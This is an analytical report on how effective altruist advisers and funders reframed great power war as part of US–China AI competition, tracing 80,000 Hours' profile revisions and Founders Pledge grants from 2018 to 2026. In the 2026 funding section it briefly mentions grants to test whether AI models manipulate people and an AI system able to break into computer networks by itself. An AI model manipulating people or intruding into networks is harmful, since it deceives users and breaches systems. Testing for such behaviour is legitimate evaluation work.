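# Great power war as a longtermist cause and its absorption into US–China AI competition

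## The cause and the organisations that took it up

A great power war is a war between states whose military and economic strength lets them shape events worldwide. World War II, the deadliest so far, killed about 66 million people, and diplomats, soldiers and scholars have worked since then to prevent another. Around 2018, a much smaller group of career advisers and donors also took up the problem. They were part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The group worried about the people such a war would kill and about what it might do to humanity's prospects over centuries.

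For some years these advisers and donors treated great power war as a problem in its own right, alongside pandemics, nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence (AI). Since then they have increasingly presented it as a danger of the race between the United States and China to build advanced AI, above all artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. If AI has become the most likely cause of a war, or the factor that would most worsen one, the shift may be good judgement. But it may also have drawn advocates and money away from talks about Taiwan, disputed borders or nuclear weapons.

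### What counts as a great power war

There is no standard list of great powers. *Great power conflict report*, which the donor adviser Founders Pledge published in 2021, defines them as states with global interests and the military strength to defend those interests against rivals. The United States, China and probably India qualify because they look set to have the three largest economies of the century. Russia qualifies because of its nuclear arsenal and its readiness to use force beyond its borders. *Great power conflict*, a problem profile by the career adviser 80,000 Hours, uses the same four but grants that one could argue for Japan, Brazil, Pakistan or several European states. An earlier talk, *Risks from Great Power Conflicts* (Tse 2018), used the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. That list includes Britain and France but not India, so a war between China and India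 would not count as a great power war.

80,000 Hours defines a great power war as one with at least one of its four great powers on each side and at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. A naval battle off Taiwan could meet this definition even if no city were hit. Founders Pledge estimated the risk of a much larger war, on the scale of World War II or above. Both organisations put the chance at about one in three, but 80,000 Hours was estimating the chance of any war that met its definition before 2050, while Founders Pledge was estimating the chance of a world war within a hundred years, so the similar figures do not show that they agree about the risk.

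### Why the long run comes into it

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is "a key moral priority of our time". The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, eventually settled on this wording for *Longtermism* (2019). The argument is that people who live in a thousand years matter as much as people alive now, that there could be a great many of them, and that some of what we do today may predictably change how their lives go.

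The two world wars are barely visible on a chart of world population, and the countries that fought them recovered faster than most people would guess. So however terrible the death toll, a longtermist who wants to rank great power war among the top causes has to show how its damage could last.

The worst lasting damage is called existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Existential catastrophe*, an entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, includes the philosopher Toby Ord's three types: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. A collapse qualifies only if it is global and irreversible. If a nuclear war killed a billion people and the survivors rebuilt over two centuries, it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

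On this view, something can matter because it raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, even if it isn't one itself. Anything that does this is a risk factor, a term the EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* also takes from Ord. Tse compares great power conflict to smoking, which kills through lung cancer and other diseases. Great power conflict could similarly cause extinction in several ways, such as mass starvation in a nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause) or a reckless race for some new technology.

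The idea is useful, but it blurs the boundary between great power war and AI as causes. If rivalry between states does most of its harm by making AI more dangerous, work on that rivalry fits about equally well under either.

### Three routes to lasting harm

80,000 Hours describes three ways in which great power rivalry could damage the long-run future, and only two of them need a war.

International tension, meaning a shared worry among states about an imminent conflict, can worsen other risks even without a war. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons for decades, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. Tension also makes it harder for states to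 solve shared problems. In 2022 China walked out of climate talks with the United States in protest over American conduct on Taiwan, and Russian delegates reportedly held up efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. Some also fear that governments hurrying to beat a rival in AI will neglect safety.

The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size is less clear. Some of the effect may run the other way, because frightened states also build defences, which can help against accidents as well as attacks.

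A great power war could itself be a catastrophe, because the powers could use nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or weapons not yet invented on an unprecedented scale. Extinction would take a war more than a hundred times as deadly as World War II. 80,000 Hours finds it hard to imagine conventional fighting killing that many people, because the logistics would be enormous and leaders would have strong reasons to stop first. The argument therefore depends on weapons of mass destruction and their aftermath, when a famine or pandemic could destroy a civilisation already weakened by the war.

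A great power war could affect the long-term future by reshaping institutions and the balance of power, since the winners redraw borders and write the rules. Fascists ran several of the most powerful countries before World War II, and afterwards the victors built international institutions around human rights and cooperation. A victorious authoritarian alliance with modern surveillance tools might instead entrench itself for a very long time. These changes could be good or bad, which complicates their use as a reason to prevent war. 80,000 Hours concedes that World War II, despite its horror, arguably left better institutions behind. Taken alone, the argument supports caring about who wins at least as strongly as it supports keeping the peace, and those two aims can conflict.

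Founders Pledge divided the same subject into five pathways: failures of global cooperation, technological disaster, nuclear war, totalitarian lock-in, and a war followed by some further disaster. It assigned subjective probabilities to each step and compared the totals. Most of the risk came from pathways in which cooperation breaks down or new technologies, such as advanced AI, go wrong. The inputs were guesses, so the ranking deserves only modest weight. AI was part of this cause from the start. Tse used it in 2018 as an example of how rivalry could turn deadly without a war, and by 2021 it was near the centre of the case.

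### How the cause fares against others

Effective altruists use three tests to choose between problems. *Want to do good?*, a chapter of the 80,000 Hours career guide, explains them for beginners. Scale is how many people a problem affects and how badly, including in the very long run. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into the problem; early workers take the easiest opportunities, so each later one tends to achieve less. Solvability is how much progress extra effort would bring. Funders often use "importance" and "tractability" to mean much the same as scale and solvability.

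Lead poisoning, for example, does well on all three. Coefficient Giving (2025), a large philanthropic funder, reports that lead causes around a million deaths a year, and that philanthropists until recently spent only $10–15 million a year on the problem. Progress is also possible. After a 2019 study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric, the country's food safety authority acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

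Great power war rates unevenly on scale, neglectedness and solvability. Its potential scale is enormous. It is not very neglected. The US State Department alone has about 13,000 Foreign Service members, and thousands more people study the subject in universities and think tanks, though few of them concentrate on the worst outcomes. The cause is weakest on solvability. As 80,000 Hours admits, scholars of international relations still disagree about when deterrence works and whether trade and diplomatic contact make war less likely, so someone who gained influence over foreign policy might not know which policies to support.

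A problem can score poorly on one criterion and still be worth working on. But these scores steer people towards niches within the field, and the niche 80,000 Hours recommends most strongly is expertise that combines international conflict with another of its top problems, such as AI. The scoring method therefore helped draw people towards AI.

### Who the organisations are

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that began in Oxford in 2011 and gives free career advice. Its name is a rough count of the hours in a working life. It says AI has been its top-ranked problem since 2016, and it announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would put its proactive effort into AI. In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) promises to change course if it stops believing that making advanced AI go well is the world's most pressing problem.

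Founders Pledge, based in London, asks technology entrepreneurs to promise a share of what they earn when they sell their companies, and advises them on where to give it. Its members have moved more than $1.7 billion to charities, according to its *Impact Summary* (2026).

Coefficient Giving is a funder that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion.

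Longview Philanthropy advises donors who give over $1 million a year and runs pooled funds, including one for frontier AI and one for nuclear weapons policy. Its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* lists nuclear war between great powers among the catastrophes it wants to make less likely.

Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, gave Longview early operating support, and granted Founders Pledge $4 million for 2025 and 2026. This funding does not mean that Coefficient Giving dictates the others' conclusions, but it makes agreement among the four organisations weaker evidence for a priority than four independent judgements would be.

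### Track II dialogues and hotlines

One of two practical tools that come up often in this field is the Track II dialogue, a series of unofficial talks between people from rival states, such as scientists, businesspeople or retired officials. The participants cannot commit their governments to anything, so they are freer to try out ideas, and they can take what they learn back home. Talks that include serving officials are called Track 1.5. Such talks matter most when official channels have closed. 80,000 Hours credits Track II work with contributing to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. In 2021, Founders Pledge judged the method highly promising and badly short of funders.

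A hotline is a direct link between governments or militaries for use in a crisis. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American U-2 spy plane on a flight to the Arctic strayed into Soviet airspace. Both sides sent up fighters, but the pilot left Soviet airspace before they met. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to write to President Kennedy to ask whether the intrusion was a provocation. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the crisis, influenced partly by the economist Thomas Schelling's research. A hotline lets one side explain an accident before the other reacts to it, but only if the other side answers.

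Neither tool belongs to a particular subject. The same two delegations can talk about missiles, Taiwan or AI.

### Three things "merger" could mean

The term "the merger" refers to the shift from treating great power war as its own cause to treating it mainly as part of the AI transition, and it covers three different claims.

It could mean that **the published case changed**, so that organisations now give readers a different reason to care. This is the easiest claim to check, because web pages and reports are public and often dated. For example, the current 80,000 Hours profile places great power conflict "among the top problems we'll face as humanity develops advanced AI systems". But an organisation can quickly rewrite an introduction, and a new one is weak evidence that anyone's work has changed.

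Absorption could mean that funding moved from work on great power war to work on US–China AI competition. Grant records are relatively firm evidence because they list amounts, recipients and dates, but they are incomplete because many donors give privately. Some grants are also hard to classify. A grant for American and Chinese experts to discuss military AI could count as peace work or as AI work, so the totals depend on how the person compiling them classifies such grants.

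Or it could mean that **the work itself changed**, so that researchers study different questions and dialogues have different agendas. This claim matters most to anyone who cares about preventing wars, but it has the thinnest evidence. Track II meetings are often confidential. A dialogue may add "AI" to its title to please a funder without changing what it discusses, or keep its old name while its members mostly discuss AI.

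The three can change independently. 80,000 Hours shifted its effort to AGI in April 2025. The following month, Founders Pledge granted $400,000 for research on how to end a nuclear war. That year it also supported a new dialogue between the United States, Russia and China on nuclear weapons, grand strategy and catastrophic risks.

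## What career advisers published, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, a few speakers were asking effective altruists to take war between great powers more seriously. By the summer of 2023, 80,000 Hours had a long profile of the problem and rated it a little below its top causes. In the same profile, 80,000 Hours now presents great power war as one of the problems of the AI era, although most of the argument and nearly all the numbers date from 2023.

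### Two early talks

Tse spoke at an effective altruism conference in London in 2018, and a transcript appeared the following March. He feared that states competing over advanced AI would take risks to get it first, much as India had started a nuclear weapons programme after its 1962 war with China. He also discussed mining the moon and asteroids, molecular nanotechnology, gene editing, and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). If either China or India cooled its own territory, it would change the weather for its neighbour too. Tse thought that most scholars of international relations were ignoring these technologies, so newcomers might find something useful to do.

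Tse was much less sure that anyone could make war itself less likely. Dialogue might achieve little between states whose interests didn't already overlap, and trade seemed to keep the peace only while leaders expected to go on benefiting from it. He mainly recommended more research. Even so, he suggested that great power conflict might be "Cause X", MacAskill's term for a huge moral problem that the movement is missing. He said people already knew about the problem but had set it aside for bad reasons.

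The other talk, *Risks from great-power competition* (Nedal 2019), went online in August 2019 and hardly mentioned AI. Dani Nedal, who taught nuclear politics at Carnegie Mellon University, began with nuclear weapons, arguing that deterrence gets harder as more nuclear powers compete, that several states were looking for smaller weapons they might actually use, and that opinion studies suggested the American public minded nuclear use less than experts had hoped. Nedal also worried about proxy wars, which tend to last longer and kill more people when great powers intervene.

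But Nedal emphasized the breakdown of cooperation most. States that fear each other may turn down deals that would benefit both, because they worry about who gains more. This is awkward for longtermists, who often urge politicians to think further ahead. A leader who does so may become less cooperative, because a rival's small advantage today could grow into a large one. AI came up mainly when Nedal was asked which countries now count as powers. He thought that Japan definitely had a say on AI, and that South Korea probably did.

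Both speakers could have argued that great power war was a serious cause without mentioning AI. Tse's case would have lost one of its examples, and Nedal's almost nothing.

### A place on the list

80,000 Hours published *Problem areas beyond 80,000 Hours' current priorities* in June 2020. The post, by its researcher Arden Koehler, drew on suggestions from six of its advisers. Great power conflict came first among the "potential highest priorities", problems that might be as pressing as the established ones but which 80,000 Hours hadn't investigated enough to know. Many of the advisers guessed that the movement should ideally put 5–20% of its resources into problems it had mostly overlooked. 80,000 Hours thought the actual share was well below that.

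The entry on great power conflict was short and did not mention AI. In it, 80,000 Hours cited the possible death toll, the harm that mistrust does to cooperation, and a gap in existing work, because the many people who try to build peace don't always aim to prevent the very worst wars. 80,000 Hours gave the problem the same provisional rating in its 2022 list.

Effective Thesis' *Preventing great power conflict*, a guide for students choosing research topics, borrowed its introduction from Tse's talk. The December 2022 version listed pandemics and climate change among the threats that rival powers would struggle to tackle together.

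In September 2021 Zach Stein-Perlman searched for work on how AI might cause a great power war and reported finding almost nothing, so he sketched some scenarios in a forum post (he has since marked it as no longer endorsed). Peter Wildeford, another user, asked why such a war couldn't start over disputed territory, as past wars had, without any new technology. Stein-Perlman agreed that it could, but he thought that subject was less neglected and that he had less to add to it. He also expected any major war before 2040 to come from the world "going crazy" rather than from the usual causes.

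His first reason does not depend on how likely each kind of war is. If everyone in a small movement looks for the question that the fewest scholars have studied, the movement will shift towards AI even if Taiwan is more likely to trigger a war.

### The 2023 profile

The war in Ukraine made the subject more vivid. In May 2023 Adam Thomson, director of the European Leadership Network, spoke about great power risk at an effective altruism conference in London. In *Getting traction on great power risks* (Thomson 2023), he called himself a former practitioner of great power risk who now tried to mitigate it. His organisation, in its summary of the talk, called great power competition the greatest single driver of catastrophic and existential risks.

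A few weeks later 80,000 Hours published its full profile, by Stephen Clare, who had also written the 2021 Founders Pledge report. In September Clare read the profile aloud for the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an episode titled *Great power conflict (Article)* (Clare, 2023).

Clare announced the profile in 80,000 Hours' *What the war in Ukraine shows us about catastrophic risks*. Many people had expected Russia to take Kyiv within weeks. Seventeen months into the war, US officials estimated that about 70,000 soldiers had died in battle, already making it worse than 80% of the wars of the past two centuries. Clare argued that nobody can reliably predict how far a war will escalate, and that weapons have improved a great deal since 1945. He included autonomous weapons among the new ones. His only other mention of AI was alongside pandemics, as something that hostile powers would find hard to manage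 together.

With this profile, 80,000 Hours moved great power war from its list of problems worth a closer look to its list of recommended problems. It considered the work among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but "less pressing than our highest priority areas", mainly because more people were already working on the problem and it looked harder to solve.

### The decisions of 2025

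*80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) appeared on the EA Forum on March 20, 2025, though 80,000 Hours dates the change to April. The organisation thought companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, and that there was still time to influence what happened before laws and norms settled.

80,000 Hours said it would do "little to no investigation" into careers unrelated to AI and acknowledged that those areas would be more neglected as a result. It would keep its old articles online but might promote them less, and it would set a higher bar for listing non-AI vacancies on its job board. It suggested that someone could start a separate organisation to advise on nuclear security careers.

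Before writing anything new, staff at 80,000 Hours would ask how much the work would help make AI go better, which they distinguished from how closely it was related to AI. An article about war could therefore qualify if war would make the arrival of AGI more dangerous. An article about troop movements on the China–India border would be harder to justify, even though 80,000 Hours counts a war between those two countries among the three it worries about most.

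One forum commenter objected that if powerful AI was only five years away, the world needed nuclear specialists to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast. The commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to give its AI work a separate brand and leave its old, broad service intact. Staff agreed that nuclear risk was still very important, and said it was in scope where it played a key role in the risks of a world with rapidly advancing AI. That scope leaves out people who want to prevent nuclear war simply because it would kill many people. Staff had considered a second website and said they might still build one.

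Another critic read the new strategy as an announcement that the analysis was finished and AI had come out as the top priority. Koehler replied that people and organisations have always needed some intermediate goal when trying to do good. That is a fair defence of having a focus, but an organisation that stops investigating the alternatives is less likely to notice when one has become more urgent.

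In June 2025, 80,000 Hours published *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, which replaced separate categories of problem with something closer to a single ranking. It also made nuclear weapons part of great power conflict, because nuclear risks are a major component of the great power wars that worry 80,000 Hours most. This is the clearest case on the list of one cause absorbing another. The fit is imperfect, since a nuclear war between India and Pakistan wouldn't meet Clare's definition of a great power war, though he flags it as a particularly likely conflict between nuclear-armed states.

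In the same revision, 80,000 Hours replaced "risks of stable totalitarianism", the danger that a dictatorship might become impossible to remove, with an article about people using AI to seize power. It put the new article near the top of the list. AI absorbed this problem more fully than it did great power conflict, which kept its name and most of its text.

### The profile then and now

The profile's opening summary is the easiest part to compare because both versions follow the same order and share many sentences.

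| Passage | Summer 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | Recommended, but "less pressing than our highest priority areas" | Recommended, and among the top problems "as humanity develops advanced AI systems" |
| How a war could start | Accidents, misunderstandings, or leaders who prefer fighting to negotiating | The same, plus AI that changes warfare and causes geopolitical upheaval |
| Why a war is a real possibility | The history of war, close calls and likely diplomatic disputes | The same, plus AI's potential to shift the balance of power |
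| Why it could be so deadly | Larger economies, stronger weapons and bigger military budgets | The same, plus AI that could boost all three and speed up the fighting |
| Chance of a great power war | About one in three in roughly 30 years | The same |
| Chance of existential catastrophe this century | 0.05–2% "due to war" | 0.05–2% "directly due to war" |
| Neglectedness and solvability | Thousands of people already work on it; progress looks very difficult | The same |
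| Recommended work | Risky bilateral relationships, crisis management, major foreign policies, and weapons control at international and national level | The same five |

Three new sentences and a rewritten verdict account for nearly all of the changes. The opening now has a warning that AI could raise the risk of war. Further down, the discussion of international tension has an extra paragraph on how a race for AI can worsen relations between states. 80,000 Hours also tells specialists in US–China relations that AI governance might be a particularly valuable focus.

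The largest addition is a section called "A race for AI might increase the risk of conflict". A leader might fear that a rival with better AI would gain an irreversible economic, military or diplomatic lead, and so attack first or race ahead despite the dangers. 80,000 Hours cites American export controls on advanced chips as evidence of existing tension. It also says that escalation is far from certain and that governments have opportunities to cooperate. Unlike the sections on war between particular countries, this one includes no forecasts.

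In 2023 Clare listed his reasons for thinking a war possible and wrote that "these considerations", together with forecasts and statistical models, led him to about one in three. In the current version, AI's effect on the balance of power comes immediately before that sentence, so it is now one of the considerations, but the estimate is still one in three. Perhaps Clare had already allowed for AI in 2023, or other changes happened to cancel it out. More likely, someone added a reason without revising the estimate.

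The existential estimate now includes the word "directly", which makes it clear, as the longer text also explains, that the 0.05–2% excludes any catastrophe that rivalry causes by making AI more dangerous. Yet this indirect risk is a large part of why an AI-focused organisation would care about war, and 80,000 Hours has strengthened its verdict on the basis of it.

The new verdict also fits poorly with the advice further down the profile, which remains close to the 2023 verdict. The profile still includes the sections on why the problem may not deserve priority. Clare still guesses that reducing conflict is at least ten times harder than reducing a more specific risk, and concludes that most readers should probably work on a specific risk unless they are unusually well suited to great power relations.

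The 2023 summary already called for experts in both geopolitics and AI. The revision gave AI a bigger part in explaining why war might happen and how bad it would be, but barely changed the practical advice.

### When the AI passages went in, and why

The additions most likely date from 2025. In a footnote to the section on an AI race, Joe Biden is a former president and Donald Trump is president, so somebody wrote or edited it after January 20, 2025. By December 2025, a stored copy of 80,000 Hours' *Great power war* had the new opening, the AI sentences about scale and the new verdict. (The same profile was titled "Great power conflict" in 2023 and again by July 2026.) An editor could have updated the footnote after the rest of the section was added, so an earlier date is possible.

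The timing of the edits fits the change of strategy, but the reason for them is still unclear. 80,000 Hours may simply have become more worried that AI would cause a war, which would have been a reasonable reaction to two years of rapid AI progress and growing hostility over chips.

Or the edits may have had more to do with the website as a whole. Staff defending the new strategy said the site didn't fully reflect how urgent they thought AI was. Binksmith, replying to questions for 80,000 Hours, hoped that an explicit focus on AGI would make the site clearer about what the organisation considered most pressing. An editor with that aim would add AI to many profiles, including some where the facts hadn't changed much. Neither remark was specifically about the war profile.

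Part of the new verdict may reflect only a change in how 80,000 Hours organizes its list. It removed the list's categories in June 2025, so the phrase about "our highest priority areas" made less sense and needed replacing.

The verdict could have changed without Clare changing his mind. He gives the probabilities in the first person, whereas the verdict uses "we". *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* quotes a description of the research process, in which 80,000 Hours asks one person to gather views from inside and outside the organisation and then settle its official position on the ranking.

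The wording alone isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is true, and more than one may be. 80,000 Hours left its forecast unchanged, which is modest evidence that the revision was mostly about how to present the problem, rather than a response to a higher estimate of the risk of war.

### Fifth of nine

Great power conflict still had its own entry on this site's list of problems in January 2026, so "folded in" overstates what happened to it. Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) reproduces the list, in which great power conflict was fifth of nine. Power-seeking AI, extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics and a group of "emerging challenges" came before it, and factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change came after.

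The fourth entry combines five problems, including the moral status of digital minds and the governance of outer space. If each were listed separately, great power conflict would rank ninth. 80,000 Hours says it is pretty sure that the exact order is wrong in at least some ways.

The short description of great power conflict on the 80,000 Hours list refers to billions of deaths in the worst cases and to arms races that could spiral out of control, but it doesn't mention AI. The descriptions of the top three entries all do, even the one on pandemics.

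An early 2026 episode of Wiblin and Rodriguez's *80,000 Hours Podcast* discussed whether AI could destroy a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack, a question described in the programme notes as one that might define the stakes of the AI race. But the episodes recommended at the end of the profile also include two whose titles are not about AI: Samuel Charap on how a ceasefire in Ukraine could lead to a wider European war, and Hugh White on the retreat of American power under Trump.

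80,000 Hours still has a page on great power conflict, ranks it among the main problems and lists things to do about it. The page no longer has an independent introduction, and 80,000 Hours may also be maintaining it less. The organization says it is "no longer actively investigating" problems unrelated to the effects of advanced AI, and that its views on them probably won't stay current. It doesn't say whether great power conflict is one of those problems. The new passages suggest that it still covers at least some of the subject, but the rest of the profile looks as if nobody is working on it.

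The forecasts in it date from March and June 2023. Clare's one-in-three estimate runs to 2050, and three of those years have passed. Taken literally, the same figure over the shorter period implies that the annual risk has risen by roughly an eighth, which seems unintended. One section gives an estimate of one million people killed or wounded in the war in Ukraine, while another still gives a toll in the hundreds of thousands.

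An old estimate of how many people work on AI risk could affect the ranking itself. To show that war is less neglected than AI, Clare estimated that about 13,000 people, nearly all of them in the US government, worked on the issues in his profile, compared with about 400 on existential risks from AI, a ratio of more than thirty to one. On its list page, 80,000 Hours now says that fewer than 10,000 people are working to reduce the risks of AI. The two AI figures may not cover the same kinds of work, and 10,000 is only an upper limit. But if the true number is around 5,000, the ratio is less than three to one, and one of the two main reasons for rating war below AI in 2023 is much weaker. Updating the estimate might therefore strengthen the case for working on war, even without arguments that link war to AI.

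Few readers are likely to check the dates. When Small Wars Journal reproduced the list for readers interested in conflict, its staff told them that 80,000 Hours updated the material on each problem daily.

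## Where the money went

The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, a pool of donations run by Founders Pledge, is a good place to check whether money followed the change in advice, because it began with a focus on relations between great powers and its managers publish its grants. But the fund is small, with less than $1.7 million in grants in 2025, and the biggest changes in funding for nuclear and peace work happened elsewhere.

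### A fund for international stability

At the launch, Founders Pledge promised "a special emphasis on risk pathways through international stability and great power relations". Its list of concerns began with war between great powers, such as a clash over Taiwan, followed by nuclear war and then AI. One early idea was an agreement between states on incidents involving autonomous weapons, which Founders Pledge hoped would calm military rivalry in the short run and lay a foundation for later efforts to govern AI.

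The early grants fitted this emphasis. In September 2023, on the fund managers' advice, private donors gave $200,000 to the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, for talks between American and Chinese experts on nuclear weapons. According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, these were the only Track II (unofficial) talks between the two countries on strategic nuclear issues, and the group had not met in person for five years. In 2024 the fund also granted $429,000 to help the US National Academy of Sciences set up a forum. Policymakers and the organisers of unofficial dialogues between the United States, Russia and China were to meet there twice a year to look for gaps and duplication.

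Outside donors also gave much larger sums on the managers' advice. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists $3,000,000 in October 2023 as seed money for a new organisation, and $2,504,000 in January 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, to start a project called "Averting Armageddon". Each gift was larger than the fund's own total payouts in 2025.

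AI was already part of the work. Founders Pledge's *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab* cites the university lab's research on AI in nuclear command and control as one reason to support it. In December 2024 the fund began planning a project with the Carnegie Endowment on the catastrophic risks of US–China AI competition, and the fund and a group of donors contributed $300,000. Carnegie had received more than eight times as much for Averting Armageddon. The difference is probably due more to a few wealthy donors than to any policy of the fund, so 2023 and 2024 are a poor baseline for measuring a trend.

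### Ten grants in 2025

The fund made ten grants in 2025, totalling $1,676,315, and Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* briefly describes each. One workable rule is to class a grant as AI-centred if AI makes up all or half of its stated subject, and as nuclear or general if AI is absent or one of several topics. The table's last column follows Founders Pledge's own grouping of grants that strengthen diplomatic channels.

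| Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Sorted as | Dialogue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Nonproliferation Studies and American Enterprise Institute | $400,000 | Research on how to end a nuclear war | Nuclear or general | No |
| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | Talks between the US, Russia and China on nuclear weapons and grand strategy | Nuclear or general | Yes |
| Center for a New American Security | $250,000 | Talks on AI governance between the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | AI-centred | Yes |
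| INHR | $200,000 | US–China talks on advanced AI, and on AI and biosecurity | AI-centred | Yes |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | Government capacity on AI and biosecurity | AI-centred | No |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning for US–China talks on AGI and superintelligence | AI-centred | Yes |
| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | Journalism about AI | AI-centred | No |
| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | Adding AI to courses for arms control specialists | AI-centred | No |
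| Brookings and Hoover Institutions | $50,000 | Briefings for US officials on the results of US–China AI talks | AI-centred | Yes |
| Inter Mediate | $40,000 | Backchannels between pairs of nuclear-armed states | Nuclear or general | Yes |

On this reading, about $990,000, or 59% of the money, went to AI-centred grants and $690,000 to nuclear or general ones. AI's share was larger among the dialogue grants, where about $640,000 concerned AI and $290,000 did not.

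The AI share depends heavily on how one classifies a few grants. The largest grant funds work on communication during a nuclear war and on how such a war might end, but it also covers how AI agents and AI-assisted negotiation might affect that process. Counting it as AI raises the AI share to 83%. One could also reasonably class the Arms Control Negotiation Academy's grant as arms control and the Institute for Progress's as biosecurity. Moving those two out of the AI column lowers the share to 44%, less than half.

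The dialogue figures also depend on whether they include talks between partners. One grant was for talks in which experts from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all American partners, were to discuss export controls among other things. Such talks might help contain a dangerous technology, but they might also help these three democracies and the United States compete with China. Without that grant, the fund spent $390,000 on AI-related diplomacy between rivals and $290,000 on other subjects, a much more even split.

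Seven of the 2025 grants, worth $1.18 million or 70% of the total, dealt with relations between rival powers, including arms control and ways of ending a nuclear war. Much of this diplomatic work was now about AI, with $490,000 going to AI-centred grants, but AI had not yet replaced diplomacy. Another $500,000 or so went to AI work with no direct bearing on relations between rivals, so almost half of the AI money still went to work that a traditional peace funder would recognise.

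### The change in 2026

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports five grants worth about $1.16 million. About $965,000 came from the fund, and the rest came from Founders Pledge's members and other donors in its community.

None of the following funding paid for dialogue between great powers. FAR.AI received $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000 to test whether AI models manipulate people, so that the European Union's AI Office could use the work when its enforcement powers began in August. The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard of test results. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $100,000 for polling and publicity in defence of the UK's AI safety institutions. Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, received $301,600 to coordinate about 130 organisations working on AI and biosecurity policy.

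Founders Pledge said it made the grants because the risks were arriving quickly, and cited an AI system that could break into computer networks by itself. It also had a deadline to meet in Brussels. These are sensible reasons to spend money on AI, but they have little to do with rivalry between states.

The five grants come from an account of AI grantmaking, so they unsurprisingly don't include a nuclear dialogue. The fund made at least three other grants in October 2026, totaling $250,000. One, for $100,000, continues a series of dialogues on AI and nuclear risk with the Berkeley laboratory and the UN's disarmament research institute. Another, for $80,000, funds work on how a conflict in space could turn nuclear, including scenario discussions between Americans and Chinese and an exercise with Russians about a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon. The third, for $70,000, funds a study of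 whether middle powers and companies could pool their satellite data so that nobody mistakes an accident in orbit for an attack.

Nearly nine-tenths of the fund's known 2026 spending, including the October grants, counts as AI under the same sorting rule, up from 59% in 2025. Funding for diplomacy between rivals has changed even more sharply, falling from $680,000 in 2025 to a known $80,000 in 2026, or $180,000 with the AI–nuclear dialogues. There may be other grants, and the year isn't over, but it would take several large ones to close that gap.

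The fund's staff also changed. Christian Ruhl managed the fund in its early years, and his research on nuclear war informed its largest 2025 grant, but he was co-lead for only part of 2026. Sammy Martin, who had previously worked on forecasting catastrophic AI risks, wrote the account of the new AI grants. The team is small, so these staff changes could be mistaken for a change in doctrine.

The stated doctrine has changed less than the grants. In Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, great power conflict and nuclear risk still form one of four portfolios. But the thesis uniting the portfolios is that cooperation between great powers is "a precondition for successfully navigating transformative technology". Peace is still essential on this view, but mainly as a means of navigating that technology.

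### A few million dollars against more than a billion

Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists together give $1 million to $4 million a year to backchannel diplomacy (Track II and Track 1.5 talks) involving the United States. It doesn't date the estimate or explain its method.

The bottom of that range looks too low. The fund's own dialogue grants came to $930,000 in 2025. In January 2026 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, announced $350,000 for American–Russian talks at the National Academy of Sciences and $400,000 for Inter Mediate's work on crisis channels (*$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2026). These grants add up to about $1.7 million, although recipients may spread some of it over more than one year. A total of $3 million or $4 million is plausible.

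AI safety receives far more money. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million, for a new research organisation called Resolution, would pay for 40 years of backchannel diplomacy even at the upper estimate of its cost.

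Other funders are growing too. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for fundraisers and donors, lists Longview at $60 million in 2025 and an expected $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation at $250 million, up from nothing. Its 2026 estimates total nearly $1.8 billion, with some double counting. That is at least 400 times Founders Pledge's estimate of funding for diplomacy.

This ratio is easy to misuse because AI safety work costs more than dialogue. AI safety laboratories buy computing power and compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. A dialogue mostly needs organisers, interpreters, flights and a room, and governments pay for official diplomacy. It would be hard to spend $1 billion a year on unofficial talks, and probably unwise to try. But the ratio does mean that AI donors could double the funding for backchannels with little effect on their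 budgets.

### What the nuclear field lost, and why

The largest withdrawal was by the MacArthur Foundation, best known for its "genius grants", and it had nothing to do with AI. The foundation decided to stop funding nuclear work at the end of 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT came out. It had given $100 million to that work between 2015 and 2020, or about $17 million a year, on top of $460 million over three decades, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*.

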